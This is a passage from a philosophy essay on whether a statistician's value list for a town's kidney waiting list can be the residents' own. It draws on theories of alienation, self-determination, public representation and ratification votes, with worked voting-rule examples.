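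Liking the result may not be enough for that second kind of ownership. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, imagine that a reliable deity provides an algorithm that turns social conditions into perfectly just laws. A badly governed country would have strong reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but Lovett and Zuehl think its citizens would still lose something. Even if the laws matched what citizens wanted, the citizens would not have brought them about. Similarly, residents could approve of everything in H without having brought it about.

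### Can a town be alienated?

Railton wrote that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. He called any other view "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo examines this passage in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*.

The words "at least if rational and aware" make the requirement weaker than it sounds. H can meet it without appealing to Helen as she is, as long as it would appeal to her if she were better informed. The requirement excludes values that could never appeal to her, but it permits some that would appeal only after she had changed a great deal.

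Philosophers also disagree about how a person must be connected to what is good for her. On the stricter reading, something is good for Helen only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo objects that things can be good for babies and cats, which can't value anything in this sense, and proposes instead that something connected with the thing must engage the person's feelings. If Ann's job is tedious, her family manipulates her and her religion only shames her, it would be alienating to insist that these are good for her. On this weaker reading, Helen doesn't need to have any attitude to "equal priority" as a principle, as long as something about it moves her, such as the relief of a man who finally comes off dialysis.

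Applying this to the council's problem also requires moving from what is good for people to what they value, and from one person to many. In the 2003 reprint of *Facts and Values*, Railton describes the value he is analysing as the kind at issue in disputes about an individual's or a group's good, but a town has no feelings for H to engage.

Lovett and Zuehl reject treating a democracy as a single agent with its own will, because that will would be distinct from its members' wills, which makes it mysterious why a member should care whether the group is autonomous. The same objection would apply to treating the town as a single agent. If H instead had to alienate no resident at all, Martin could veto any list that ignored blame, another resident could veto any list that included it, and the town would have no values.

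A third possibility is to look at what residents do together. Lovett and Zuehl favour an account on which two people jointly intend to paint a house blue if each aims for them to paint it together, their plans for doing so are compatible, and each is ready to do a share if the other is. When the house turns blue as a result, both are authors of its colour, though neither controlled it alone and no mind besides theirs was involved.

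Stilz applies a similar idea to colonial rule. A well-meaning foreign government might protect its subjects' basic rights, so that they do well as "takers" of its institutions. They would still have a complaint as "makers", because they could not see the institutions as their joint creation. Stilz thinks a government's claim to rule depends on both protecting basic rights and having a wide majority affirm their part in the shared enterprise. People can come to affirm this even after a bad beginning. American plantation owners overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but 93% of voters eventually supported statehood.

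People can affirm a shared enterprise and still dislike its decisions. Stilz would rather have her university colleagues choose whom to hire, even when she disagrees with them, than have a dean impose the candidate she prefers. Similarly, Martin could think H is mistaken and still accept it as the town's answer if he had a real part in reaching it. This is much less plausible if he always loses, and Stilz accepts that some groups are so persistently alienated that the shared enterprise has no value for them.

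The analogy is limited because accepting a common government is different from accepting a common list of values. Critics also doubt that affirmation can establish so much even for governments. David Miller, a political theorist, argues that such theories risk turning into nationalism if they use culture to identify the people, or into voluntarism if they require the people to affirm the regime that governs them. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) objects that Stilz gives inconsistent weight to people's felt wish not to share politics with particular others.

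The council could face a version of that last problem if some residents feel alienated from H only because it puts them on the same footing as drinkers. *Justifying self-determination* offers a way to discount this feeling by treating alienation as structural. On this view, people are alienated when others define their group negatively or put it in a political position that injures its members' civic standing. Heavy drinkers might then have a complaint about the original 60% even though Owen says he is content, while the majority's discomfort would not count as alienation. This fits the suspicion that some complaints deserve more weight than others, but the test then depends less on what people accept and more on a judgment about injustice, which residents may also dispute.

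### Mirrors and the missing original

Revel and Pénigaud suggest two standards for any attempt to represent a public. The *mirror criterion* says that citizens must be able to recognise themselves in the picture, because they cannot govern themselves without some shared idea of who they are and will not consent to power unless they feel seen. The *reflective criterion* says that people should think about their own aims alongside other people's conflicting values and reach considered judgments. They classify an ordinary poll as meeting only the first standard and a deliberative poll as meeting both.

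H could fail both. If the statistician worked alone, no resident reflected on anything, and residents may not recognise themselves in the result.

Revel and Pénigaud deny that what a town really wants exists apart from the procedures that represent it. If they are right, H can't be defended as accurate on the ground that it captures what the town really wants. Suppose four of seven voters rank three options in the order a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first choices wins, the winner is a. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, b wins by nine points to eight. The two rules pick different winners from the same ballots, and neither rule is obviously wrong.

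Other rules select statements that *bridge* a divide. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans like another. A bridging rule picks the second because its lowest support in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. If the parties are the same size, though, 45% of people like the first and only 32.5% like the second.

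Some answers are still worse than others. Option c loses under both rules in the seven-voter example, so anyone who reported it as the group's choice would need another justification. Revel and Pénigaud call a representation reasonable if it changes when people's preferences change, helps the public interpret itself, and is not presented as infallible. They compare it to a compass, which can guide travellers without fixing their route.

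Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, are less opposed to Revel and Pénigaud's view than they seem. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow "the will of humanity", which they think technology can detect. They define it as the set of every individual's final, deliberate preferences about possible futures, and represent it as a table with one row for each person. They do not say which rule should turn the table into a decision, and Revel and Pénigaud's voting example concerns that missing rule. Revel and Pénigaud add that the rows are less stable than they appear, because people may express different preferences in a secret ballot and in a public one.

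If Revel and Pénigaud are right, H cannot belong to the town by matching an existing collective will. They care instead about whether people can make sense of the result and reclaim it as their own. They also want such results to inform decisions without binding anyone.

### Putting the list to a vote

The council could settle the matter by asking residents to ratify H. A vote gives residents the last say, which no prediction can do. It doesn't need a collective will to exist beforehand, and everyone can see how each ballot counts. Revel and Pénigaud object that people cannot give informed consent to an AI system's opaque way of combining their views. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, holds that citizens must be able to endorse the laws that bind them as their own, so they have to be convinced even when the laws are good.

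But most voters will not have attended a weekend of briefings. Lafont notes that if they decide without knowing the participants' reasons, their uninformed opinions will cancel out whatever the deliberation gained. Some theorists would therefore let the participants decide by themselves, which Lafont opposes. If we trust the participants for their better judgment, a panel of experts might do better still. If we trust them because they resemble everyone else, that alone is no reason to prefer their opinions after deliberation to the ones they arrived with.

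The council would do better to publish the reasons, allow time for debate, and then hold the vote. If residents still reject H, they have not adopted it as their own, even though it may fit their commitments.

A sceptic will ask who gets to vote, since patients from neighbouring towns may use the same waiting list. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* defines and criticises the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. If the council followed that principle, the vote would ratify H as the values of a larger region, not of the town. The town can't settle who belongs to it by a vote either, because it would first have to decide who may vote on that question. Ratification therefore starts from a boundary that it cannot justify. The council can at least say which boundary it used, and let patients from outside the town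 argue their case even if they cannot vote.

Turnout matters too. If 30% of residents vote and 55% of them approve, only 16.5% of residents have endorsed H. The result may still bind the town under rules the town accepted earlier, but the council shouldn't report H as what most residents value.

The wording can decide the result even when nobody misunderstands it. Suppose H makes three changes. Twenty residents want only the first and second, 20 want only the first and third, 20 want only the second and third, and 40 want none. If people vote for the package when they like most of it, it passes by 60 to 40. If they vote on each change separately, every change loses by 60 to 40. Separate votes avoid passing changes that most residents oppose, but they can produce contradictory majorities, as happened with the three claims about the drinker. The council could hold separate votes first and then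 ask residents to confirm the combined result. It could also test different wordings on small random samples and postpone the vote if a change of phrase reverses the outcome.

How often the community votes also matters. A single permanent vote would leave later residents under what Lovett and Zuehl call the "dead hand of the past". But a council that keeps holding votes until it wins can win by luck. If H has a 20% chance of passing in any one vote, and the votes are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five votes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Requiring two approvals a year apart would reduce the chance to 4% for one pair of votes, and would also guard against the kind of reversion that followed America in One Room. Residents should be able to repeal H on the same terms.

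With these precautions, ratification can settle who decided, at least for now. It can't guarantee that H fits the town's deeper commitments, because voters can be as stubborn as the composer. It also doesn't restore a minority's value that H has deleted, although the campaign gives the 20 residents a chance to object.

### Values that do not agree with each other

The statistician assumed that the town's own values must be consistent, but some inconsistencies are compromises. Suppose Martin's side wants a four-point penalty for heavy drinkers, Helen's side wants none, and they agree on one point. No single principle explains the one-point penalty. A statistician who changed it to zero or four would make the town's policy more consistent but undo the residents' agreement. If both sides accepted the compromise freely, it is the town's own, perhaps more clearly than a principle that only one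 side believes.

Others are real conflicts. Many residents may share Helen's two values of making kidneys last and not punishing illness. These contradict each other only if each is supposed to settle every case. If each is just one consideration among others, a person can consistently hold both, and can reasonably regret what she gives up when she has to choose. Deleting one value would end the conflict, but it would also discard something people care about.

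By contrast, nobody can sensibly defend a flat contradiction, such as the view that this patient both caused his illness and did not, as a compromise. The town might report that its residents disagree, but it cannot base a decision on both answers.

The council also has to treat patients consistently. When two people need its one kidney, the one who doesn't get it is entitled to know why. Revel and Pénigaud adopt List and Pettit's idea that a group that acts must maintain a coherent account of itself, so that others know what to expect from it. If the council counts fault against a patient on Monday and ignores it for a similar patient on Tuesday, the first patient can fairly complain, even if the town sincerely holds both values.

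This gives the council a reason to make its rules consistent, but the town doesn't have to give up either value. The council could publish both, say how much each will count this year, and record that residents disagree about the balance. Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries of public opinion to report irreconcilable differences as well as common ground. An assistant that residents consult about the town's values could do that. The system that matches kidneys to patients would follow the published rule until residents changed it.
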